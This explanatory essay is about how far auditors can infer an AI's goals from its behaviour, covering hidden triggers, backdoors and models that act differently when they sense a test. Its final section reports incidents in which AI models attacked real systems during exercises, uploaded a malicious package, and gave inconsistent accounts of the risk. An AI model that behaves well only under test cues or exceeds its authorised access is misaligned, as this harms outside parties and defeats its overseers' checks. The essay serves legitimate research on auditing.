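Asking Nell how likely rain is would settle the matter if she answers truthfully, but paying her for accuracy would not. A common method pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it rains and 1 − *q*² if it does not, where *q* is the probability she reports. Omar does best by reporting his real estimate of 2/3. Nell also does best by reporting 2/3, because an accurate report is worth more to her if it rains. Showing them both the same evidence does not help if they agree on how strong it is, because Bayes' rule then multiplies their odds on rain by the same factor and they continue to bet alike. They would bet differently if both became convinced that the probability of rain was exactly 1/2.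 Nell would still accept whenever 2*x* is greater than *y*, but Omar would accept only if *x* is greater than *y*.

The trade-off doesn't affect the bets, but it matters when beliefs can change. An AI model that recommends a dangerous drug may believe the drug is safe, or it may not care about the patient. Better information would stop the recommendation only in the first case.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its choices either, because an observer may still not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known measure of patients' health. It predicts the treatments' effects accurately for ordinary patients, but an observer wants to know what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at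 a fixed level. In one model of the world that fits everything observed so far, the first treatment would succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. In another model that fits equally well, the rates would be 80% and 40%. The AI may believe either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which past behaviour rules out a choice in a new environment. Roughly, a choice is easier to rule out if the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an AI will not take a particular unsafe action, even without knowing what it will do instead. The proof assumes that the AI acts optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment.

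### Radical interpretation

A questioner who relies on what Nell says also has to know what she means. If she used "likely" for the odds at which she would bet, she could truthfully say that rain is "two-thirds likely" while expecting it with a probability of 1/2. Philosophers call the task of working out an agent's beliefs, desires and meanings all at once "radical interpretation". The term comes from Donald Davidson, who published a paper with that title in 1973, and David Lewis published another with the same title in 1974.

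Davidson imagined an interpreter who does not know the speaker's language. If the speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter can conclude that the words mean "it is raining", but only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about the weather and says what he believes. Davidson's "principle of charity" therefore requires the interpreter to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent. An interpreter following this principle would favour attributing a probability of 1/2 to Nell if she had just seen a reliable forecast giving that figure.

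Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person, whom he called Karl, determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He listed several constraints. For example, Karl should have the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, and they should make sense of what he does. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, these constraints exclude interpretations that fit Karl's behaviour but that nobody would take seriously, such as the interpretation that he always acts against his own wishes.

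Davidson and Lewis differed on what to conclude if several interpretations remain. Davidson compared them to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are different numbers for the same facts. The comparison fits rewards that differ only in their units, but not Nell and Omar, who would act differently if they agreed on the forecast. Lewis thought that if someone proved that two radically different interpretations perfectly met all the constraints found so far, this would only show that there were more constraints to find. A further problem is whether there could be differences that no behaviour would ever show.

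### Inferring the motives of language models

Language models combine several of these difficulties. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), we can often infer what an animal believes because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure what it believes and what it wants. We also cannot easily check its words against its actions, because in a conversation its only actions are its words. So when a model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement, if either, expresses what it believes.

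In some experiments, though, behaviour reveals a model's motives almost perfectly. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The researchers then trained other networks to infer both from the character's behaviour. These networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, but the best one identified the moral outlook only 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a dissertation on the same kind of experiment, reports 49% for moral outlooks.

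Motivations were easy to identify because they directly affected what the characters did most often. A character that wants wealth, for example, keeps collecting it. Outlooks were harder to infer, since a character that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or be looking for an ally. Some of this difficulty may come from Llama itself, because the characters did not always act according to their assigned outlooks. When a warden offered a "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training caused such behaviour.

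The near-perfect result for motivations would not carry over to an ordinary audit. The networks chose among only four motivations and had seen thousands of labelled examples, whereas an auditor's list of possible goals may not include the actual one. The characters also had no reason to hide their motivations. Even so, the networks became less accurate when a different language model played the characters.

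Other researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reconstructs reward functions from toxic and non-toxic responses. The reconstructed functions closely match human judgements, but the paper reports that more than one reward function can explain the same responses. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the range of possible rewards by concentrating on pairs of responses that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over objectives instead of a single one. The distribution narrows over successive rounds of evidence, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts for which the auditor should not trust the inferred objective.

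A narrow distribution is reassuring only if the method's assumptions about how the model chooses are correct. A method that assumes the model tends to produce the responses it values most gives no probability to the possibility that the model values something else and produces those responses for another reason. More data of the same kind will narrow the distribution further without testing that assumption. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It therefore supplements observations of an agent's behaviour in a navigation task with evidence from inside the model about how it represents the environment and its plans.

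## How many questions would rule out a hidden disposition?

Watching an agent reveals little about a goal that affects its behaviour only in rare circumstances. A hidden disposition is a tendency that shows only under particular conditions, and its trigger is the input or circumstance that brings it out. For example, a model with goal B might answer exactly as honest A would unless the conversation contains a certain phrase. Unlike a completely scripted model, this one can be distinguished from honest A by a question containing the phrase, but the auditor does not know what the phrase is.

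### Sealed machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published thought experiments about a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter can press its buttons and watch its display but cannot open it. The machine's current state determines what it displays, and the current state and the button pressed together determine its next state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. Suppose the experimenter presses buttons a thousand times. We can design a second machine that counts the presses, displays what the first would have displayed for the first thousand, and then does something different, so the experiment gives the same result on both. A longer experiment would distinguish these two machines, but it would not distinguish the first from a machine designed to count further before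 changing its behavior.

Counting requires states, so it helps to know a limit on their number. Suppose two machines have at most *n* states each. If they ever respond differently to the same presses, some sequence of fewer than 2*n* presses reveals it:

1. Take the states of both machines together, at most 2*n* of them, and group those with the same display.
2. Split any group whose members lead to different groups when someone presses the same button, and repeat.
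3. If a round splits no group, later rounds won't either, because every press now takes members of the same group to the same group.
4. Each round before that adds at least one group, and there cannot be more than 2*n* groups, so the splitting stops after fewer than 2*n* rounds.

An experimenter who can restart the machine can therefore learn everything about how it behaves by trying every sequence of fewer than 2*n* presses.

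Being able to restart the machine matters because a press can destroy the information the experimenter wants. Moore illustrated this with a four-state machine like the one below.

| State | Light | State after pressing L | State after pressing R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the light is off and the machine is in state 1. If the experimenter presses L, the light goes on, as it would from state 3. Both states lead to state 4, so no later press can tell them apart. If the experimenter presses R instead, the light stays off, as it would from state 2, and both of those states lead to state 3. The experimenter can therefore never find out that the machine was in state 1, even though for any two states there is an experiment that tells them apart. With two copies of the machine in the same state, the experimenter could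 press L on one and R on the other, and the two lights would reveal the state. An auditor of an AI model can often do this by starting several conversations from the same saved point.

### The combination lock

A limit on the number of states makes the task finite, but it can still be impractically long. In lecture slides on testing, Yannakakis illustrates this with Moore's argument about a machine that works like a combination lock. Each correct symbol moves the lock one step forward, and only the complete combination opens it. With *n* states and *d* symbols there are *d*ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations, and the tester may have to try them all.

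A lock with ten steps and ten symbols has eleven states and ten billion combinations. Trying them all at one attempt per second would take more than 300 years. Overlapping the attempts does not help much, since each press completes at most one new sequence of ten symbols. Choosing each attempt based on earlier ones does not help either, because every wrong combination gets the same response and rules out only itself.

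If the lock clicked after each correct symbol, the tester could find the symbols one at a time, in at most a hundred attempts. A hidden disposition is likewise much easier to find if the model's behaviour changes slightly when a question comes close to the trigger.

A language model's trigger could be far harder to guess than this combination. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, so an auditor who assumes that the trigger is an ordinary phrase has fewer sequences to try, but the auditor needs a basis for that assumption other than the model's answers.

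An auditor may only want to check that a machine matches a known description, which is easier than identifying it from scratch. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow showed in the 1970s how to construct complete tests for this. The tests are manageable if the machine has no more states than the description, but each extra state it might have multiplies their length by roughly the number of possible inputs. Ten extra states are enough to hide the ten-step lock inside an otherwise harmless machine.

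### How many random questions are enough?

Some triggers are less specific than a combination. For instance, a model might behave badly whenever someone mentions a certain company, and an auditor who asks enough varied questions will eventually mention that company.

Suppose the auditor draws questions at random and a fraction ε of them contain the trigger. Each question misses it with probability 1 − ε, so *m* independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Since 1 − ε is never more than *e*^(−ε), this is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). To keep the chance of missing the trigger below η, it is therefore enough to ask

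*m* = ln(1/η) / ε

questions, and when ε is small, hardly fewer will do. For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. A trigger that appears in one question in a million therefore takes about three million questions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the figures for a trigger that appears once in a thousand questions, which are 2,996 questions for a 95% chance and 4,606 for 99%. Greater confidence is thus fairly cheap, whereas a trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many questions.

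Three million questions are far too many for a human interviewer but not for a program. The program must also detect the bad behaviour. If it detects only half of all cases, or if the model misbehaves only half the time when the trigger is present, the auditor needs twice as many questions.

The questions must also be independent. Repeating a question that lacks the trigger will never reveal the disposition, and three million variations on a few templates may all lack the trigger too.

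The auditor usually doesn't know ε. If *m* questions uncover no trigger, the auditor can rule out, at the 95% confidence level, triggers that appear in more than about 3/*m* of such questions. After three million clean answers, the auditor would probably still have missed a trigger that appears once in a hundred million questions. If the model then answered a billion questions a day, it would encounter this trigger about ten times a day. Questioning can therefore refute the claim that a model has no trigger, but can't verify it.

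### When real use differs from the test

The calculation assumes that the trigger is as common in real use as in the auditor's questions. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow. A customer in a snowy region will drive in snow on nearly every trip, so the test results provide little evidence about how safe the car is for that customer. This can happen even if the model is hiding nothing, though a trigger may also be rare in tests because it depends on whether there are signs of testing.

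Srivastava proves a lower limit on the error in estimating how much harm a model will do in use. Let ε be the frequency of the trigger in testing and δ its frequency in use, and let *L* be the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. For an auditor who draws *m* questions at random from the test distribution, the average error is at least

(δ*L* / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

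for a safe model or for an otherwise identical model with the trigger. The proof compares these two models. They answer alike unless a question contains the trigger, so with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ the auditor gets the same transcript from both. But their harm in use differs by at least δ*L*, so a single estimate cannot be accurate for both.

For example, suppose one model does harm whenever a trigger is present and never otherwise, while a second model never does harm. The trigger appears in one test question in a million but in one real conversation in ten, so the first model does harm in 10% of real conversations. After 100,000 test questions, the auditor has probably seen identical answers from both models. Estimating the rate of harm at 5% would be off by five percentage points for either model, and estimating it at zero would be off by ten for the harmful one. Srivastava's conservative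 bound implies that the average error must be at least 2.3 points.

One might expect an auditor who chooses each question after reading the earlier answers to do better. Srivastava considers this case too, and allows the auditor to ask anything. The proof places the trigger at random, using a function that assigns each possible input to the trigger set with probability ε. The assignment is such that knowing whether earlier questions were in the set says nothing about the next one. Every question then has the same chance ε of hitting the trigger, however the auditor chooses it, and *m* questions have at most a chance *m*ε of hitting it at all. Until that happens, all the answers are the same as a safe model's, so the auditor has nothing to adapt to. The average error is therefore at least

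(ε*L* / 4)(1 − *m*ε).

This bound contains ε where the bound for random questions contains δ, which makes it much weaker. In the example, it requires an error of less than one in four million. The reason, as Srivastava acknowledges, is that a trigger set made up of a random fraction ε of all inputs also contains, on average, a fraction ε of whatever users send. This construction therefore cannot make a trigger rare in testing and common in use. An auditor who assumed the model was safe would be off by only one in a million on average. The result shows that clever questioning cannot find a randomly placed trigger any faster, but not that an auditor who can ask anything must overlook a large risk.

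Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone with secret information can include the trigger in every real use even though no auditor with realistic computing power can find it through questions alone.

These results concern the worst case. As Srivastava notes, they do not imply that ordinary training produces such models. They also assume that a model with a trigger behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, like a lock that never clicks. (For an auditor who can look inside the model, Srivastava's bound depends on how accurately a tool can read its internal state, and no longer on how rare the trigger is in testing.)

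An auditor who knows something about the possible triggers can also get by with far fewer questions than one who asks at random. If the trigger must be one of 10,000 known phrases, 10,000 questions are enough, even if each phrase appears only once in a billion ordinary conversations. The number of questions needed therefore depends on which triggers the auditor considers possible.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

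Even an auditor who can read a program's entire code and has unlimited time has no general method that always determines what the program will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the idea with a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, under the rule that a program must never open a certain safe. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out without touching the safe and then opens the safe. The program breaks the rule if and only if the computation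 stops. A gatekeeper who could always tell whether a program would break the rule could therefore tell whether any computation would stop, which Turing showed to be impossible.

In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when the paper appeared in November 2026, no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a gatekeeper who proved the program safe would also have proved the conjecture. Watching the program run for a million steps without opening the safe would not show whether it ever will.

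Watching a program can refute the claim that it never opens the safe, but cannot verify that claim. Pérez-Acle shows that some rules are even harder to check. The table shows, for each rule, whether some procedure would eventually confirm every violation, or every case of compliance, without ever making a mistake.

| Rule | Every violation? | Every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the safe | yes | no |
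| It publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it holds | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request | no | no |

A program can break the secrecy rule by publishing a shorter report for one secret than for the other. An observer who has seen the two reports match so far cannot tell whether the shorter one has ended or is just slow. Similarly, an observer waiting for an answer cannot be sure that none will come.

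Rice's theorem shows only that no single method works for all programs. Many individual programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints a greeting and stops. A method can also give only reliable verdicts if it is allowed to give none for some programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it and is not typical of programs in general.

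Rice's theorem also applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. It doesn't cover whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can easily decide, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Whether a model "has goal B" falls under the theorem only if we define having the goal by the model's behaviour. If two models could behave identically but have different goals, the theorem would not apply to that difference, though questioning could not reveal it either.

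Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to programs with a fixed limit on their running time and memory. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that properties of such programs are decidable, because one can check every case. Every real computer has such limits, so the obstacle for an actual AI model is the amount of computation required. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must, for some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit itself. The number of cases is an even bigger obstacle. A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length. An auditor who can only ask questions would have to try them one by one to rule out a hidden disposition, while one who can read the code may be able to reason about many inputs at once.

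### Do these theorems show that alignment is unverifiable?

Two papers from 2026 build on Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can fully verify an AI system's alignment, roughly whether it reliably pursues the goals its designers intended. One of them, *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), argues that a verification procedure can have any two of three properties but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), generality (it covers all possible inputs and does not reject aligned systems), and tractability (its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size).

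| The procedure is | It cannot be | Agarwal's argument |
|---|---|---|
| sound and general | tractable | Checking a simple neural network on all inputs is computationally hard in the worst case, and for models that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules it out. |
| sound and tractable | general | Two networks can behave identically but differ internally, and so in alignment. A sound procedure must give both the same verdict. |
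| general and tractable | sound | The procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, and another network could agree on all of those but misbehave elsewhere. |

The last row applies Moore's argument to neural networks. The argument also applies directly to interviews, where the auditor has only a finite transcript. But it depends on Agarwal's assumption that the verifier has only finite access to the system's behaviour. A verifier that can read the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can sometimes establish a fact about infinitely many inputs. For example, if all the weights in the last layer are zero, the network gives the same output for every input.

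The first two rows require incompatible definitions of alignment. To apply Rice's theorem, Agarwal assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes. To show that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be general, the paper assumes that two networks can compute the same thing but differ in alignment. Its example is rearranging a network's hidden units and adjusting the connections so that every output stays the same.

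Agarwal supports the assumption about internal differences with evidence that networks which perform equally well in training often behave differently later. But those networks compute different functions that agree only on the inputs somebody has tried, whereas the rearranged network gives the same output as the original on every input.

What the trilemma means therefore depends on how we define alignment. If alignment depends only on behaviour, the middle row fails, and the other two describe the computation needed to check all inputs and the limits of finite testing. If alignment also depends on internal facts that make no difference to behaviour, the middle row holds for anyone who judges by behaviour. Because the two systems behave identically, a procedure could not then be both sound and general however much computing time it had, so the supposed choice between three properties disappears.

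Agarwal's practical advice does not depend on the trilemma. An auditor can use exact methods on small enough systems, certify a system for a limited range of inputs, or test it on random inputs and report a statistical guarantee. That guarantee is the one calculated above, so it holds only for inputs similar to those tested.

In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed avoiding undecidability by building only AI systems that are certain to halt. In response, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite system can in principle be checked exhaustively, though this may take an impractical amount of time, just as chess has finitely many positions but too many to examine. Gumbau Mezquita then cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every safety property whether it holds across *all* finite hardware configurations. An auditor of one model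 on known hardware does not need such a guarantee, but Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that modifies itself might turn into any of these configurations.

The paper's central theorem is also about self-modification. Suppose a rule determines how each system will behave after its next modification, given how it behaves now, and the rule makes some safe systems unsafe. Then keeping the same safety status after the modification is a non-trivial property of a system's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every system whether it has that property.

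A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it cannot, but this does not follow, because a question with no general method of solution can still have a provable answer in particular cases. For example, a program that rewrites itself every night to alternate between two harmless greetings never stops changing, but a short proof shows that it will always be harmless.

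The paper's conclusion depends on systems being able to carry out any computation and modify themselves without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting these modifications can avoid the theorem. Developers could also require a system to prove that each new version is safe before it runs, though this would block some versions that are safe but hard to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a supervisor able to understand a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and so equally hard to verify. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a small, fixed program, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

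Gumbau Mezquita also describes a series of models, each facing a longer test than the last. Version *t* correctly answers questions 0 to *t*, which make up the whole test at that stage, and answers all later questions wrongly. Each version gets a perfect score, although it fails on infinitely many questions. Like Moore's counting machine, this example shows that such a model could exist. Gumbau Mezquita says that whether a particular AI system behaves this way is an empirical question that can't be settled by a general theorem.

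## What if the agent can tell that it is being tested?

Suppose a model with goal B answers exactly as honest A would whenever it notices signs of a test, and otherwise pursues that goal. We will call this model masked B. Its trigger is the absence of those signs, so an auditor whose questions all carry them will never hit the trigger, no matter how many questions they ask.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only while the test lasted. Repeating the test would only have produced more clean results. Researchers found higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on the road.

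A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, even if it has no concept of a test. For example, if test prompts are neater than real ones, a model that behaves better when prompts are neat is evaluation-aware.

### Policies that agree in every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes a respondent by a policy, which gives the probability of each answer *a*:

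π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*).

Here θ is a hypothesis about the respondent's internal state, such as which goal it has, and *h* is the conversation so far. The signal *z* is anything the respondent notices that is evidence about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro counts a hypothesis as verifiable only if the test can distinguish it from every other hypothesis.

The paper's theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of possible conversations, that policies may depend on *z*, and that there are two hypotheses whose policies agree throughout the test but differ outside it. Under these assumptions, no test with this protocol can tell the two hypotheses apart, which the paper calls "normative indistinguishability".

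For the proof, write *h*ᵢ for the conversation before question *i*. The probability of a transcript is

Σ_z P(*z* | test) × Πᵢ P(question *i* | *h*ᵢ) × π_θ(answer *i* | *h*ᵢ, question *i*, *z*).

The first two factors depend on the test, not on the respondent's goal. The last is the same for honest A and masked B because they give the same answers under every signal that occurs in the test. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does any score the evaluator calculates from transcripts.

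The proof is short because the third assumption already supplies the agreement in testing. The result depends little on the number of conversations being finite, since honest A and masked B would also agree on infinitely many questions asked in the same setting. It depends more on the signal, which lets masked B answer the same question differently in a test and in real use. A longer experiment would eventually expose Moore's counting machine, but an auditor could ask masked B every question that users will ever ask and still miss the difference.

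How much the theorem should worry an auditor depends on how likely training is to produce a policy like masked B's. Santos-Grueiro reports that about 1,500 training examples were enough to make a small language model switch its behaviour on a cue, in reply to the objection that training should favour simpler policies that ignore the signal. But those examples taught the switch directly, so they show that a model can learn it easily, not that ordinary training would teach it. A model may also behave well only in the format its developers used for training and testing because it has not learned to behave well elsewhere, and the test cannot distinguish this fragility from a deliberate strategy.

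### How far can behaviour in use differ from behaviour in tests?

Masked B can act on the difference between tests and real use only to the extent that it can perceive that difference. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound. Let *R* be the setting, which is a test or real use with equal probability, let *Z* be what the respondent observes, and let *A* be what it does. *I*(*Z*; *R*) is how much information *Z* carries about *R*.

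1. The respondent's behaviour depends on the setting only through what it observes. It therefore cannot carry more information about the setting than the observations do, so *I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *R*).
2. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities of each behaviour in tests and in real use, and let *M* be their average. Then *I*(*A*; *R*) = ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.
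3. Let *V* be the largest difference between *P* and *Q* in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Since *M* lies halfway between them, each differs from *M* by *V*/2. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, a difference of *d* requires a divergence of at least 2*d*². Both divergences are therefore at least *V*²/2, and so is *I*(*A*; *R*).
4. It follows that *V*²/2 ≤ *I*(*Z*; *R*), or

*V* ≤ √(2*I*(*Z*; *R*)).

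The information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the respondent has 0.02 nats, the gap is at most √0.04, or 0.2, so any behaviour can be at most 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. A cue that is right 60% of the time carries about this much information. A respondent that misbehaves whenever the cue points to real use will misbehave in 60% of real conversations and 40% of tests, a gap of 20 points.

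An auditor would soon catch that respondent, because it misbehaves in 40% of tests. A respondent that misbehaves in real use but never in tests needs signs of real use that never appear in tests. If we set the probability of misbehaviour in tests to zero in the second step, 0.02 nats allow misbehaviour in at most about 6% of real conversations. An auditor is therefore safer when cues are weak than the general bound suggests, provided the auditor runs enough tests to notice occasional misbehaviour.

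Guaranteeing a very small gap is much harder. The bound limits the gap to one percentage point only if the respondent has at most 0.00005 nats of information about the setting, which is roughly what it gets from a cue that is right 50.5% of the time. At 0.5 nats or more, the bound allows a gap of any size. A respondent that always recognises the setting has about 0.69 nats.

*Z* also has to cover everything the respondent observes, including the questions. If auditors ask about weapons far more often than users do, the topic alone is a cue that the respondent is being tested.

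### A grid and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts but only half the time in real use, though the lava is just as deadly. One policy avoids lava regardless of the guardrails. Another takes a risky shortcut to save steps whenever it detects too few guardrails. The table shows how often each policy failed in 100,000 simulated attempts per setting.

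| Policy | Failures in testing | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.4% |

More attempts on the same kind of layout would not distinguish these policies, but a few attempts without guardrails would. The auditor only needs to know or guess that guardrails are the cue. Even then, a failure would not show whether the policy was trying to save steps. Santos-Grueiro also describes a policy that fails without guardrails because it needs them to find its way.

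For the language-model demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to print the label "refuse" after a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) that announced an evaluation, and "comply" after one that announced deployment. With these two prompts, the model printed the intended label every time, even for requests it had not seen in training.

It did far worse when the system prompts conveyed the same thing in other words. Only 15.9% of 2,880 outputs had the intended label.

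| Meaning of the reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

When the model printed a label, it printed "refuse" in 959 of 960 cases, so there is almost no sign that it distinguished evaluation from deployment. It had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. Two thirds of the outputs contained no valid label, so much of the drop from 100% to 15.9% reflects a failure to keep to the format, although Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as a measure of how uncertain the model's policy is outside the standard test.

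The experiment is also limited because the model only printed labels. It did not refuse or carry out any request, and printing "comply" causes no harm. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to switch between two outputs on an explicit cue, but not that a model would recognise a test without such a cue, or that it would hide a goal if it did.

### How often do frontier models recognise tests?

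Larger models can recognize a test without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about every transcript, for instance whether the purpose was to get a useful result or to evaluate the model. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

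Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a different collection of 1,000 transcripts and found values of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for transcripts in which the model acted as an agent.

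With these AUROC values, a model could behave very differently in tests and in real conversations. If the AUROC is 0.89, some cut-off score flags at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real conversations, and if it is 0.76, at least about 31 points more. A model that behaved well on transcripts that scored above the cut-off and badly on the rest would show a gap of that size. The real conversations came from public sources, though, so the gap on a company's own traffic could be different.

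This method relies on questioning too. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately answering wrongly. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. On two sets of test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but usually did when asked about the interaction's origin.

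Researchers can also look for unprompted remarks that a model makes about being tested. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted a sentence "to test if I was paying attention". A year later, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of some tests for scheming. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that it often understood exactly what a test was for. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *‘I think you’re testing me’*, Nolan (2025) quotes that model as telling researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

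The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. These percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. They are also probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, several teams have strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with it, and Li and colleagues report that doing so changed safety-relevant behaviour. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, OpenAI concludes that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the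 findings on evaluation awareness.

### When a model treats the real world as a test

The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can also be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

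In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as evidence that the model attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning after only about 1% of actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but in context it usually ignored it or explained it away.

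The researchers also edited what the model had seen and reran it from points in the transcript. When they added evidence that the internet was real at the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious upload, the share of reruns in which it said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

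Such experiments change *z* while keeping most of the conversation the same, which an ordinary interview doesn't do. In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged with the target (69% without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted had a much larger effect, reducing engagement to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data.

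Asking Mythos 5 directly gave less stable results. It normally acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. When it contradicted itself, at least one of the two answers cannot have been an honest report of its beliefs. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

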